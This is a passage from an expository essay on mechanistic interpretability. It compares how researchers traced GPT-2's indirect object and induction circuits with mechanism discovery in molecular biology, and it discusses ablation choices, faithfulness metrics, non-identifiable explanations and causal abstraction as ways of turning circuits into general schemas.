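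These four are the S-Inhibition heads, the source of the earlier label "subject inhibition". They send the Name Movers two signals, one indicating which name is repeated and the other indicating where it first appeared. The position signal has the larger effect. The label therefore stands for an activity that researchers partly understand, although Wang and colleagues could not explain why these heads attend where they do.

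The S-Inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", so they must get the position of the first one from elsewhere. Patching the paths into their values led to four more heads:

- Two attend from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues called them Duplicate Token heads.
- Two attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, which is how induction heads behave.

Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect the induction heads' keys and found two. Tests on repeated sequences of random tokens supported these identifications. The induction heads' role is unusual here because the S-Inhibition heads use their output as a signal of position rather than as a prediction of the next word. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how this works.

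Finally, they knocked out all three Name Movers, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Repeating the path patching on the damaged network revealed eight Backup Name Movers, which mostly take over only when the Name Movers are missing. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including three heads that the steps above don't identify.

Each step has a rough counterpart in molecular biology:

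| Step in GPT-2 | Counterpart in molecular biology |
|---|---|
| Start from the predicted name and find the heads that write it | Start from the finished protein and look for the energy-rich amino acids that form it |
| Ask what directs the Name Movers to one name | Ask what puts the amino acids in order at the ribosome |
| Find the heads that detect the repetition, and recognize induction heads among them | Recognize reverse transcriptase as a part of how retroviruses copy themselves |
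| Look for the previous-token heads that induction heads need | Infer from the template's hydrogen bonds that amino acids need adaptors |
| Disable the Name Movers and find their backups | Disable a gene and find that a related gene takes over |

Most of this is backward chaining, with modular subassembly once a familiar part appears. It also involves schema instantiation, where the schema is a short algorithm that would solve the task: find the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one left. The Duplicate Token, S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads fill these three roles.

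But the algorithm has no role for heads that lower the right answer's score or act as backups for other heads. Someone who started from it and stopped once every role was filled would have missed ten of the heads, much as the biochemists' reaction schema left out RNA. Wang and colleagues found them because they tested every head at each step. They did not search the network's other main components, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. GPT-2 could still do the task when any single MLP after the first layer was removed, but not when all of those MLPs were removed, so they do something that the circuit description leaves out.

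### Knockouts, stimulation and patching

Ablation is the network counterpart of a knockout in biology, and in both cases the result depends on what replaces the missing part. Suppose a component always outputs about 5, whatever the names are, and later components depend on that value. Setting the output to 0 will disrupt them even though the component carried no information about the names.

Wang and colleagues used averages instead. Averaging a component's output over sentences with three unrelated names keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it outputs some name, and removes what varies, such as which name. They did not average over the original sentences because those all repeat a name, so the average would still have contained that clue.

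Compensation also works differently in the two fields. When an animal is bred without a gene, other genes may adjust as it grows. GPT-2's weights don't change during an ablation, so the Backup Name Movers must already have been able to compensate. Wang and colleagues suspect that this ability comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they didn't test the idea.

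In biology, stimulation means activating a part and observing what follows. Turning up a learned feature in a network is a close match. Patching is more controlled because the researcher inserts activity that the same component produces on another input, whereas an electrode may drive a cell in a way that never happens naturally.

One of Hoagland's experiments is the closest parallel to path patching in the protein work. He attached radioactive amino acids to transfer RNA, isolated the RNA, and added it to microsomes. Most of the radioactivity moved into protein, even with a large excess of ordinary free amino acids present. If the radioactive amino acids had detached and entered by another route, the ordinary ones would have greatly diluted them. He had therefore followed a contribution along one path, as Wang and colleagues did when they patched a head's effect on a single target.

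### What automation changes

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, and since 2023 researchers have automated much of the search. ACDC, by Conmy and colleagues, tests the connections in a network and removes those that make little difference to the task. It works backward from the output to the input, so it is an automated form of backward chaining.

Attribution patching makes the search cheaper by estimating the effect of a patch instead of performing it. If *a* is a component's activation and *m* is the measure of success, then

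change in *m* ≈ (*a*_patched − *a*_original) × ∂*m*/∂*a*

The last term is the slope, or how much *m* changes for a small change in *a*. If a patch would lower an activation from 2 to 1 and the slope is 0.5, *m* should fall by about 0.5. One backward pass gives the slopes for every component, so researchers can score all 144 heads in GPT-2 small without running 144 patches. The estimate assumes that *m* changes linearly with *a*, so it can be inaccurate when the network's response is curved. Still, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites evidence that this method can outperform the earlier automated search. *CircuitKIT* (2026) collects thirteen discovery algorithms in one software library.

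Attribution graphs, which researchers have used on production-scale models since 2025, speed up the search for a mechanism and change which parts are used to describe it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes graphs whose nodes are learned features, such as one for refusal, and whose edges show how strongly one feature affects another. *ADAG* (2026) builds such graphs automatically, groups features that have similar roles, and has a language model describe each group and check the description. Researchers no longer have to use whole attention heads as the parts, but they then depend on the features their method has learned.

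Automated search also introduces another source of error. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods average their scores over all the examples of a task and return one circuit. If the network handles some examples one way and the rest another, the average can hide the difference. Working from one prompt at a time avoids the averaging, but researchers then have to decide which graphs show the same mechanism.

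These methods also start from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to remove connections and reports that the agent finds faithful circuits for behaviours that weren't in its training. This is the clearest case of one discovery helping with the next, but the agent carries over skill at searching rather than producing a description that a researcher could fill in for a new case.

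Automation has sped up backward chaining more than it has replaced Darden's strategies. Someone still has to work out what the parts do, and known schemas and modules are most useful for this step. Language models have begun to help with it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to identify their roles. Its answers looked competitive with those of human experts.

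However, Claude could recite the indirect object circuit from memory, down to individual heads. To see how much this mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy on that circuit didn't fall substantially until more than 70% of the results were scrambled. Memory alone therefore can't explain its performance, but it may well have helped.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* by using 84 small circuits whose workings they knew by construction and leaving out the indirect object task. Their best agent chose the right role from five options for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common role. The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed more often when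 testing those hypotheses, because their plans were incomplete, their code didn't run, or they left a hypothesis unresolved.

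## Checking the single case before abstracting from it

Before researchers abstract from a candidate description, they need to know how good it is. Machamer and colleagues distinguish descriptions of how something possibly works, how it plausibly works and how it actually works. A how-possibly description would account for the phenomenon if it were true, while a how-actually description is also true of the system.

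Whether a description is correct is a separate question from whether it has gaps. Watson's scheme of holes in RNA had an activity for every stage but was wrong. Like any how-possibly description, it needed more evidence. Zamecnik's diagram was right about the activation of amino acids but, like any sketch, needed more parts.

The three-step algorithm for GPT-2's indirect object task, which drops the repeated name and outputs the other, is a how-possibly description. It would produce the right answers, but so would other procedures. Only experiments on the network can show whether GPT-2 works this way.

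### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit against three criteria. Let *M* be the whole network and *C* the circuit. *F*(*C*) is the average logit difference (the right name's score minus the wrong name's) when they ablate everything outside *C*.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the network, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small. The whole network scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

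**Completeness** requires the circuit to include everything the network uses for the task. Suppose a network contains two copies of the same circuit, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and answers correctly if either one works. *C*₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the mechanism. To detect this, researchers remove the same parts, *K*, from the circuit and from the network. For every subset *K* of the circuit,

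|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. If *K* is all of *C*₁, the circuit has nothing left, while the network still answers correctly through *C*₂.

**Minimality** requires every component *v* to matter. For each *v* there should be some set *K* such that removing *v* makes a large difference once *K* has gone:

|*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)|

If the circuit consists of both copies, a part of *C*₁ seems useless until somebody removes *C*₂.

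Every head in the indirect object circuit passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1% of the network's total. Completeness was harder to check because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads and found small gaps. When they searched for the worst subsets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the network's entire score, so the circuit leaves out something that GPT-2 can use.

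A simpler circuit, without the ten Backup and Negative Name Mover heads, had a gap of only 0.1 from the whole network, which makes it more faithful than the full circuit. Anyone who relied on faithfulness alone would have chosen the description that omits these heads.

The definitions of these terms vary between papers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), completeness means that performance collapses when the circuit itself is ablated, so the ideal score is 0.

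### How the ablation changes the score

A faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the activity outside the circuit. Suppose a circuit leaves out one unit, with activation *u*, and the network's logit difference is 4 − (*u* − 2)². On the task's sentences *u* is always 2, so the logit difference is 4. On the reference sentences used for ablation, *u* is 1 half the time and 3 the other half.

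| Replacement for *u* | Value | Logit difference | Share of the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the reference sentences | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| Activity from one reference sentence (resample ablation) | 1 or 3 | 3 | 75% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The circuit is the same in all three rows. Resampling lowers the score because each sampled value is one away from 2, even though their average is 2.

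Real circuits show similar differences. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the published indirect object circuit at 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with resample ablation. With replacement values trained to keep the output close to the full network's, it scored 0.906. (Their scale sets the fully ablated network at 0 and the intact one at 1, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' 87%.)

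Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then varied the method on the indirect object circuit. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the faithfulness score substantially. Ablating connections at specific word positions, which best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, gave a median score well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matches GPT-2 on average but often not on a particular sentence.

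Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, built from a known program, that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resample ablation, which puts the same information back. Neither answer is wrong, but researchers have to say whether working out positions is part of the task.

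The same applies to GPT-2. Miller and colleagues suggest using zero ablation to find the mechanism that makes a name likely to come next, and mean ablation to find what determines which name, given that one comes next. A schema should therefore state what the ablation held constant, since another network may lack it.

### Wrong answers as evidence

GPT-2 small gives the wrong name in just under 1% of Zhang and colleagues' test sentences. With mean ablation, the published circuit and several automatically discovered ones matched the network on at least 97% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. When a circuit didn't reproduce GPT-2's mistake, it usually gave the correct name.

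Zhang and colleagues then restored 63 omitted contributions from heads at particular positions. On new sentences, the circuit now reproduced 75% of errors, up from 14%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. With random additions of a similar kind, it reproduced a median of 29% of errors.

Some of the restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with what the heads would carry for "snack", the circuit switched to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. So the object can influence which name GPT-2 chooses, although it isn't part of the three-step algorithm. The original circuit is a better description of how GPT-2 succeeds at the task than of how it chooses a name.

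Reproducing a model's errors doesn't show that researchers have understood what each part does. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. It replaces a part's activity with activity that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, if a head carries only the position of the first "John", its activity from another sentence whose repeated name first appears in the same position should work just as well. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes circuits in networks trained with most weights at zero, which should make them unusually easy to analyse. It checks the circuits with mean ablation, but they were not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing.

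### Backup components and gene knockouts

Backup components make ablation misleading because they take over the function of the component that was removed. When GPT-2's Name Movers were ablated, the Backup Name Movers made up for most of the lost performance, so someone who ran only that experiment might have concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter.

Knocking out a single gene shows whether an animal can manage without it, but not necessarily what the gene normally does. Mice without the gene *MyoD* develop apparently normal muscle, but they have more activity in a related gene, *Myf5*, and mice without either gene form no skeletal muscle. The result of knocking out *MyoD* alone therefore doesn't show that the gene has no role in making muscle.

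The opposite mistake is to include a backup as if it were always active. Wang and colleagues found that only four of the eight Backup Name Movers closely resembled ordinary Name Movers before the knockout. One of the others mostly attended to the wrong name and copied it. An explanation of GPT-2's normal prediction should give the backup heads a small role or none, but an explanation of why the prediction survives damage needs to include them. A schema that doesn't specify whether it covers normal prediction or recovery from damage could appear to fail in a network that has the same main mechanism but no backups.

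Redundancy can also make the wrong circuit look good. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compares sets of attention heads in one of Meta's Llama language models. For several languages, keeping only a comparison set and setting all other heads to zero preserved accuracy better than keeping only the proposed circuit. Yet removing the comparison set from the intact model did much less damage than removing the circuit. Researchers therefore need to test a circuit both by keeping only its parts and by removing them along with any suspected backups.

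### When many explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely, and they apply the same idea to explanations. By their definition, two explanations are incompatible if they give different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

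They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations in two ways:

1. **Circuit first.** They ran every possible subgraph as a network on its own and kept those that made no errors. For each one, they listed every consistent way to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR.
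2. **Algorithm first.** They started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The second search covered only two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both fitted the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

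Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks trained to compute logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first match. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

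Logic gates are an extreme case, because two inputs allow only four combinations and many procedures produce the same outputs for all four. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that language models may differ, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

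In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from real language models. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a repeated sequence, but they used groups of words that differed in how common they were. The circuits differed in their connections, yet they also worked on the words used to extract the others. The connections shared by the circuits for most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

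This variety is fairly harmless for generalization, since a schema would omit the connections that vary. Rival algorithms would be a more serious problem, because each would lead researchers to look for something different in the next network. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't search for rival algorithms, so their result doesn't rule them out.

Méloux and colleagues discuss two main responses. One is to accept several explanations and judge each by whether it helps people predict or control the network. The other is to add criteria for choosing among them. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a different algorithm. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out, and in combining several kinds of test.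 They also allow that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for instance, has two formulations that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

Someone who only wants to control one network can reasonably accept several explanations of it. Doing so is riskier for someone writing a schema, because explanations that lead to the same predictions about one network may lead to different predictions about another.

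### Choosing by explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose choosing between valid explanations by their "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these from several traditions in the philosophy of science and mark three as most important:

- **Simplicity.** An explanation can be simple because it has few entities, because its description is short, or because a short program could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and the field hasn't settled on one.
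- **Fruitfulness.** The explanation should predict data that nobody had when they devised it.
- **Being hard to vary.** Small changes to the explanation should make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation *E* by log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*), where *k* measures complexity, and ask whether any nearby explanation scores higher. If an extra clause raises the first term by 3 and adds 10 to the complexity, it isn't worth adding.

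The indirect object circuit is reasonably fruitful. Since GPT-2 seems to find the right name by detecting which one is repeated, Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating both names would cause errors. They added sentences like "Mary had a good day", and the network rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence instead mentioned John, the name already repeated, the error rate fell to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

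Backup components show why an explanation should be hard to vary. If ablating a component has no effect, a researcher can always say that another component took over, but the same reply could defend any proposed circuit. It becomes testable only when the researcher names the backups and predicts what will happen when they are ablated too.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations well on accuracy but poorly on fruitfulness and unification (how well one explanation connects different observations). Induction heads are a partial exception because they help with many tasks. Fruitfulness is probably the best of these criteria for choosing what to abstract, because it requires new evidence. Simplicity is a weaker guide as long as measures of it disagree, and an algorithm like the one for identifying indirect objects can be simple because it omits what causes the errors.

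### What to show before abstracting

Researchers should first state the behaviour, the inputs and what the ablation holds constant. The circuit they propose should reproduce the network's errors, or they should limit their claim to the network's correct answers. The circuit should also survive a second, well-motivated ablation and the joint removal of likely backups. Finally, it should predict a new result better than at least one rival algorithm does.

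Few circuits will pass all of these checks, but parts of a description can be sound even if others are weak. For the GPT-2 circuit, a researcher could reasonably abstract the Name Movers' copying and the S-Inhibition heads' steering now, as long as the schema marks the rest as unknown.

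## Writing a schema from a circuit description

Turning a checked description into a schema means replacing constants with variables and named parts with roles, keeping the order of the stages and how they depend on one another, and stating the conditions under which the mechanism starts. The induction circuit has only two main parts, so it shows these steps more clearly than the indirect object circuit does. Researchers at Anthropic described it in 2021 in small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs.

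### The induction circuit on six tokens

If each word in the text "One red fox saw another red" is one token, the circuit should make "fox" more likely as the next token, because "fox" followed "red" the first time.

The previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "fox" carries the record "red". At the second "red", the induction head turns the current token into a query and compares it with keys computed from these records. It gives each position *j* a score *s*ⱼ, and the share of attention that position *j* receives is

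*A*(6, *j*) = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*₆))

If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, the shares are as follows:

| Position | Token | Record of the previous token | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | red | One | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | fox | red | 5 | 0.967 |
| 4 | saw | fox | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | another | saw | 0 | 0.007 |
| 6 | red | another | 0 | 0.007 |

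Finally, the induction head copies the token at the position it attends to, which raises the logit of "fox". Position 2 gets almost no attention, although its token is "red", because the head compares the query with the records, not with the tokens themselves.

This account predicts that erasing all the records would leave six equal scores, so the head would spread its attention evenly. It also predicts that moving the record "red" from position 3 to position 5 would make the head attend to "another" and raise that word's logit instead.

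### From particular heads to roles

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues identified head 4.11 (head 11 in layer 4, counting from zero) as a previous-token head and head 5.5 as an induction head. A description of a particular case might read: head 4.11 records "red" at position 3, and at position 6 head 5.5 uses that record to attend to position 3 and raise the logit of "fox".

The easiest step is to replace the constants. "Red" becomes A, "fox" becomes B, and the position numbers become "wherever B followed A" and "the current position". But the claim that A and B can be any tokens needs evidence. A model might predict "fox" after "red" because the phrase was common in its training data. Testing the model on sequences of random tokens largely excludes that explanation, so it provides better evidence.

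The next step is to replace each named head with its role. Machamer and colleagues define a function as the role that an entity or activity plays in a mechanism, as when a sodium channel gates the flow of sodium. So head 4.11 becomes "one or more heads that record the preceding token", and head 5.5 becomes "one or more heads that match and copy". The schema has to allow for more than one head in each role because Wang and colleagues found two main heads of each kind.

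The schema replaces the circuit's layer numbers with the requirement that one head be in an earlier layer than the other. The layers don't have to be adjacent, but they must be different, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use what each other writes. This requirement alone rules out little, since about 92% of the pairs of heads in GPT-2 small are in different layers. The schema must also include the requirement that the later head computes its keys from what the earlier head writes.

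The last operation is to state the set-up conditions. For the sodium channel, these include the positions and charges of its parts, and enabling conditions such as temperature and pH, which textbooks often leave out. Machamer and colleagues point out that most of these features are parts of the mechanism rather than inputs to it. The induction circuit requires at least two successive layers of attention, some information about word order, and an earlier A within the stretch of text the network can process. If different tokens followed A on different occasions, the schema doesn't specify which match determines the prediction.

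Machamer and colleagues also think "output" is a misleading name for the end of a mechanism. Here the finishing condition is a higher logit for B, and the network may still predict something else if other components outweigh the circuit.

| Stage | Schema | An instantiation in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | A occurred earlier, followed by B, and A is now the current token | A is "red" and B is "fox" |
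| Record | One or more heads add a record of the preceding token to each position | Head 4.11 records "red" at the position of "fox" |
| Match | One or more heads in a later layer compare the current token with the records and attend where they agree | At the second "red", head 5.5 attends to "fox" |
| Copy | The later heads raise the logit of the token they attend to | Head 5.5 raises the logit of "fox" |
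| Finish | B has a higher logit than it would without these stages | "Fox" has a higher logit |

The right-hand column is a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues used random tokens to test where the heads attend, so the copying stage needs a separate test. This is important because later heads in the indirect object task use the induction heads' output mainly as a signal of position. The same head can fill different roles in different schemas.

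### Keeping the connections and dropping the parts

A schema can be even more abstract. In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, Levy and Bechtel (2013) argue that researchers can sometimes explain a mechanism's behaviour by the pattern of causal connections among its parts, without saying what they are. They illustrate this with network motifs, small patterns of connection that recur in systems such as gene regulation.

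One such motif is the feedforward loop, in which X activates both Y and Z, and Y also activates Z. If Z needs both inputs and Y takes time to build up, Z responds to X only when X lasts long enough for Y to build up. This holds whichever molecules X, Y and Z are.

The induction circuit has the same three arrows if X is the text, Y the previous-token head and Z the induction head, but it matches and copies tokens and doesn't filter out brief signals. The arrows alone therefore don't explain either system. An explanation of the gene circuit also needs to include Y's delay and the fact that Z requires both inputs, while one of the induction circuit needs to include what each connection carries and what the receiving part does with it. A schema for the induction circuit could omit the fact that the parts are attention heads, which would let a network without attention instantiate it, but it has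 to include the steps of recording, matching and copying.

Stinson (2013), in *Abstract Models, Generic Mechanisms*, argues that a schema represents a generic mechanism, which is a real thing in the world considered only as a member of a type. On this view, a schema describes something real even though it is so sparse that it may seem to describe nothing in particular. Stinson offers this as the solution to a tension in the new mechanists' work. They hold that scientists mostly want schemas, yet Craver requires a how-actually explanation to get the details right and argues that generalizations don't explain.

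On Stinson's view, heads 4.11 and 5.5, considered only as a recorder and a copier, would be a generic mechanism inside GPT-2. The schema could then be a how-actually description of GPT-2 without specifying which heads are involved, though it might explain less as a result. Stinson's proposal clarifies what a true schema would describe, but researchers still need a way to test whether a given network contains that mechanism.

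### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal version of such a test. It checks whether a simple causal model and a detailed one respond to interventions in the same way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm. The test needs a high-level causal model, with a few variables and a rule for each, and an alignment map that links each variable to some part of the network's activity.

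Researchers then carry out interchange interventions:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. In the high-level model, run the base input but give one variable the value it has on the source input. Note the answer.
3. In the network, run the base input but replace the activity aligned with that variable by the activity from the source input.
4. Check whether the network gives the same answer as the model.

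This is patching with a specific prediction of the result. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of interventions in which the two answers agree.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects, (*x*₁, *x*₂) and (*x*₃, *x*₄), are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. *B*₁ is 1 if *x*₁ = *x*₂, *B*₂ is 1 if *x*₃ = *x*₄, and the answer is "yes" if *B*₁ = *B*₂.

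Now take a small network adapted from theirs, with inputs of 0 or 1. Its first layer has four units, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

With *p* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *q* = *h*₃ + *h*₄, the later layers compute

*y* = ReLU(|*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*))

and the network answers "yes" if *y* is 0. The alignment map links *B*₁ to *h*₁ and *h*₂ together, and *B*₂ to *h*₃ and *h*₄ together. In each case the variable is 1 if its two units are equal.

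Let the base input be (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the algorithm outputs "no". The network has *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, which gives *y* = 0.01, also a "no". Let the source input be (0, 1, 0, 0), in which the first pair differs. Setting *B*₁ to its source value makes both variables 0, so the algorithm's output changes to "yes". Copying *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the source makes *p* = 1, so *y* falls to 0 and the network's output also changes to "yes".

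With this alignment, every intervention on *B*₁ succeeds, so accuracy is 100%. If *B*₁ were aligned with *h*₁ alone, the swap in the example above would change nothing, because *h*₁ is 0 in both runs, and the network would wrongly stay at "no". That alignment gets 11 of the 16 combinations of inputs right, or about 69%. A partly wrong alignment can therefore score well above half, which makes an accuracy figure hard to interpret without a comparison.

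Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a network trained on the same task, in which researchers could not align the algorithm with groups of neurons. The algorithm did match after they rotated the space of activations, much as removing *x* from two mixed neurons can work when disabling either neuron doesn't. They learned the rotation with distributed alignment search, which rotates the activations, swaps some of the new coordinates, rotates back, and adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's.

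### Matching any algorithm to any network

When researchers learn the alignment map, the map itself may perform part of the computation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, an unrestricted map can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task. The main conditions are that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, that for each possible answer, every layer has some state that leads to it, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps.

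If every input produces a distinct state in a layer, an unrestricted map can label those states with whatever values the algorithm requires. When a swap creates a new combination of values, the map can translate it back into any state that makes the later layers give the right answer.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. On the pairs task, linear maps worked much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which seems to show where the network keeps the variables. With flexible maps, the difference disappeared. The most flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

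They then tried the indirect object task on Pythia, a family of language models, using an algorithm with one intermediate variable for the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The largest model they tested began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently flexible map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training. A linear map's accuracy followed the model's performance more closely. They found this suggestive but could not give a formal reason to prefer linear maps.

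The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, and finding it from limited data is harder. One algorithm for the pairs task, which stores the first object, stayed near 50% with every trained map. In the indirect object task, a learned map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data.

### Replies to the objection

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it with an older argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which implied that almost any physical system implements any computation if implementation is defined loosely enough. In their view, the matched network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets researchers fully control the network in the algorithm's terms. But a good explanation should also predict what the system will do on new inputs. For example, a child who uses the algorithm above to solve the pairs task with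 shapes and faces, and who can tell up from down, should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows.

This is a good reply for anyone who wants to generalize, and Sutter and colleagues agree that generalization should matter. It also makes the test stricter, because a researcher must show that the same alignment works on inputs not used to find it. For the induction schema, a researcher could learn an alignment on common words and test it on rare ones.

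Others limit the map. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes it in advance by keeping some of the network's activations unchanged, so no learned map can overfit. This presumably makes a variable spread across many activations harder to find. Restricting the map to linear functions is a compromise, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that it isn't safe either.

Their thought experiment starts with a model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, then adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but affects nothing. Suppose this neuron's value is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". Another direction represents number. Its value is −1 for any singular subject, and the model writes "are" if that value rises above 0. A linear map can pick out a diagonal direction halfway between the two. Replacing a "man" sentence's value along this diagonal with the value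 from a "woman" sentence adds 3 to both the gender and number values. The number value rises from −1 to 2, so the model writes "The man next to the counter are". Gender then appears to control the verb, although the model never uses it for that. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report finding such false features in real models, on agreement and on two-digit addition.

Requiring each high-level variable to have its own part of the network narrows the choice further. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares the first pair, giving *D*₁, and separately computes the final answer from all four inputs, giving *D*₂, without ever comparing the second pair on its own. One can still recover *B*₂ by checking whether *D*₁ and *D*₂ agree, so the circuit counts as implementing the two-variable algorithm if the map is flexible enough. But setting *B*₂ to a fixed value then requires changing how *D*₂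 is computed.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) identifies which changes of description avoid this problem. If each variable corresponds to a block of coordinates, every such correspondence survives when researchers re-describe the inside of a block in any reversible way or move its coordinates elsewhere. Any other change breaks at least one correspondence. In a small experiment, interventions on whole blocks had roughly the same effects when carried over between separately trained networks. This suggests filling a schema's roles with whole blocks, since the coordinates inside a block may differ between networks for no important reason.

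### What keeps a schema from being empty

A schema is uninformative if researchers could fill its roles in almost any network. The induction schema avoids this partly because only whole attention heads can fill its roles. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one is in an earlier layer than the other, and few are likely to record, match and copy as the schema requires. A rotation of the 768 numbers that GPT-2 small keeps at each position has 294,528 adjustable values, so a researcher who needs a rotation to find the circuit should ask for more evidence than one who can point to two heads.

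Running the same search on an untrained network with the same architecture is a useful comparison. If the search fills the roles equally well there, the match is not evidence of what the trained network learned. The alignment should also work on new inputs, for the reasons Geiger and colleagues give.

Both checks could miss a false feature like the one in the gender example, because the gender neuron is reliable on new sentences too. Ablation would expose it, since erasing that neuron during a normal run changes nothing. For the induction schema, the equivalent test erases the record of A at B's position in ordinary repeated text. If the schema fits, the later head should stop attending to B, and B's logit should fall.

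## What abstraction and idealization remove

A schema that passes these tests still leaves out most of what happens in the network it came from. Whether the omissions matter depends on the schema's intended use, so researchers need to know what they have removed.

Scientists can simplify a description of a mechanism in two ways. Abstraction leaves out detail without saying anything false. Idealization includes something known to be false, usually because the truth would make the description too complicated or a calculation too hard.

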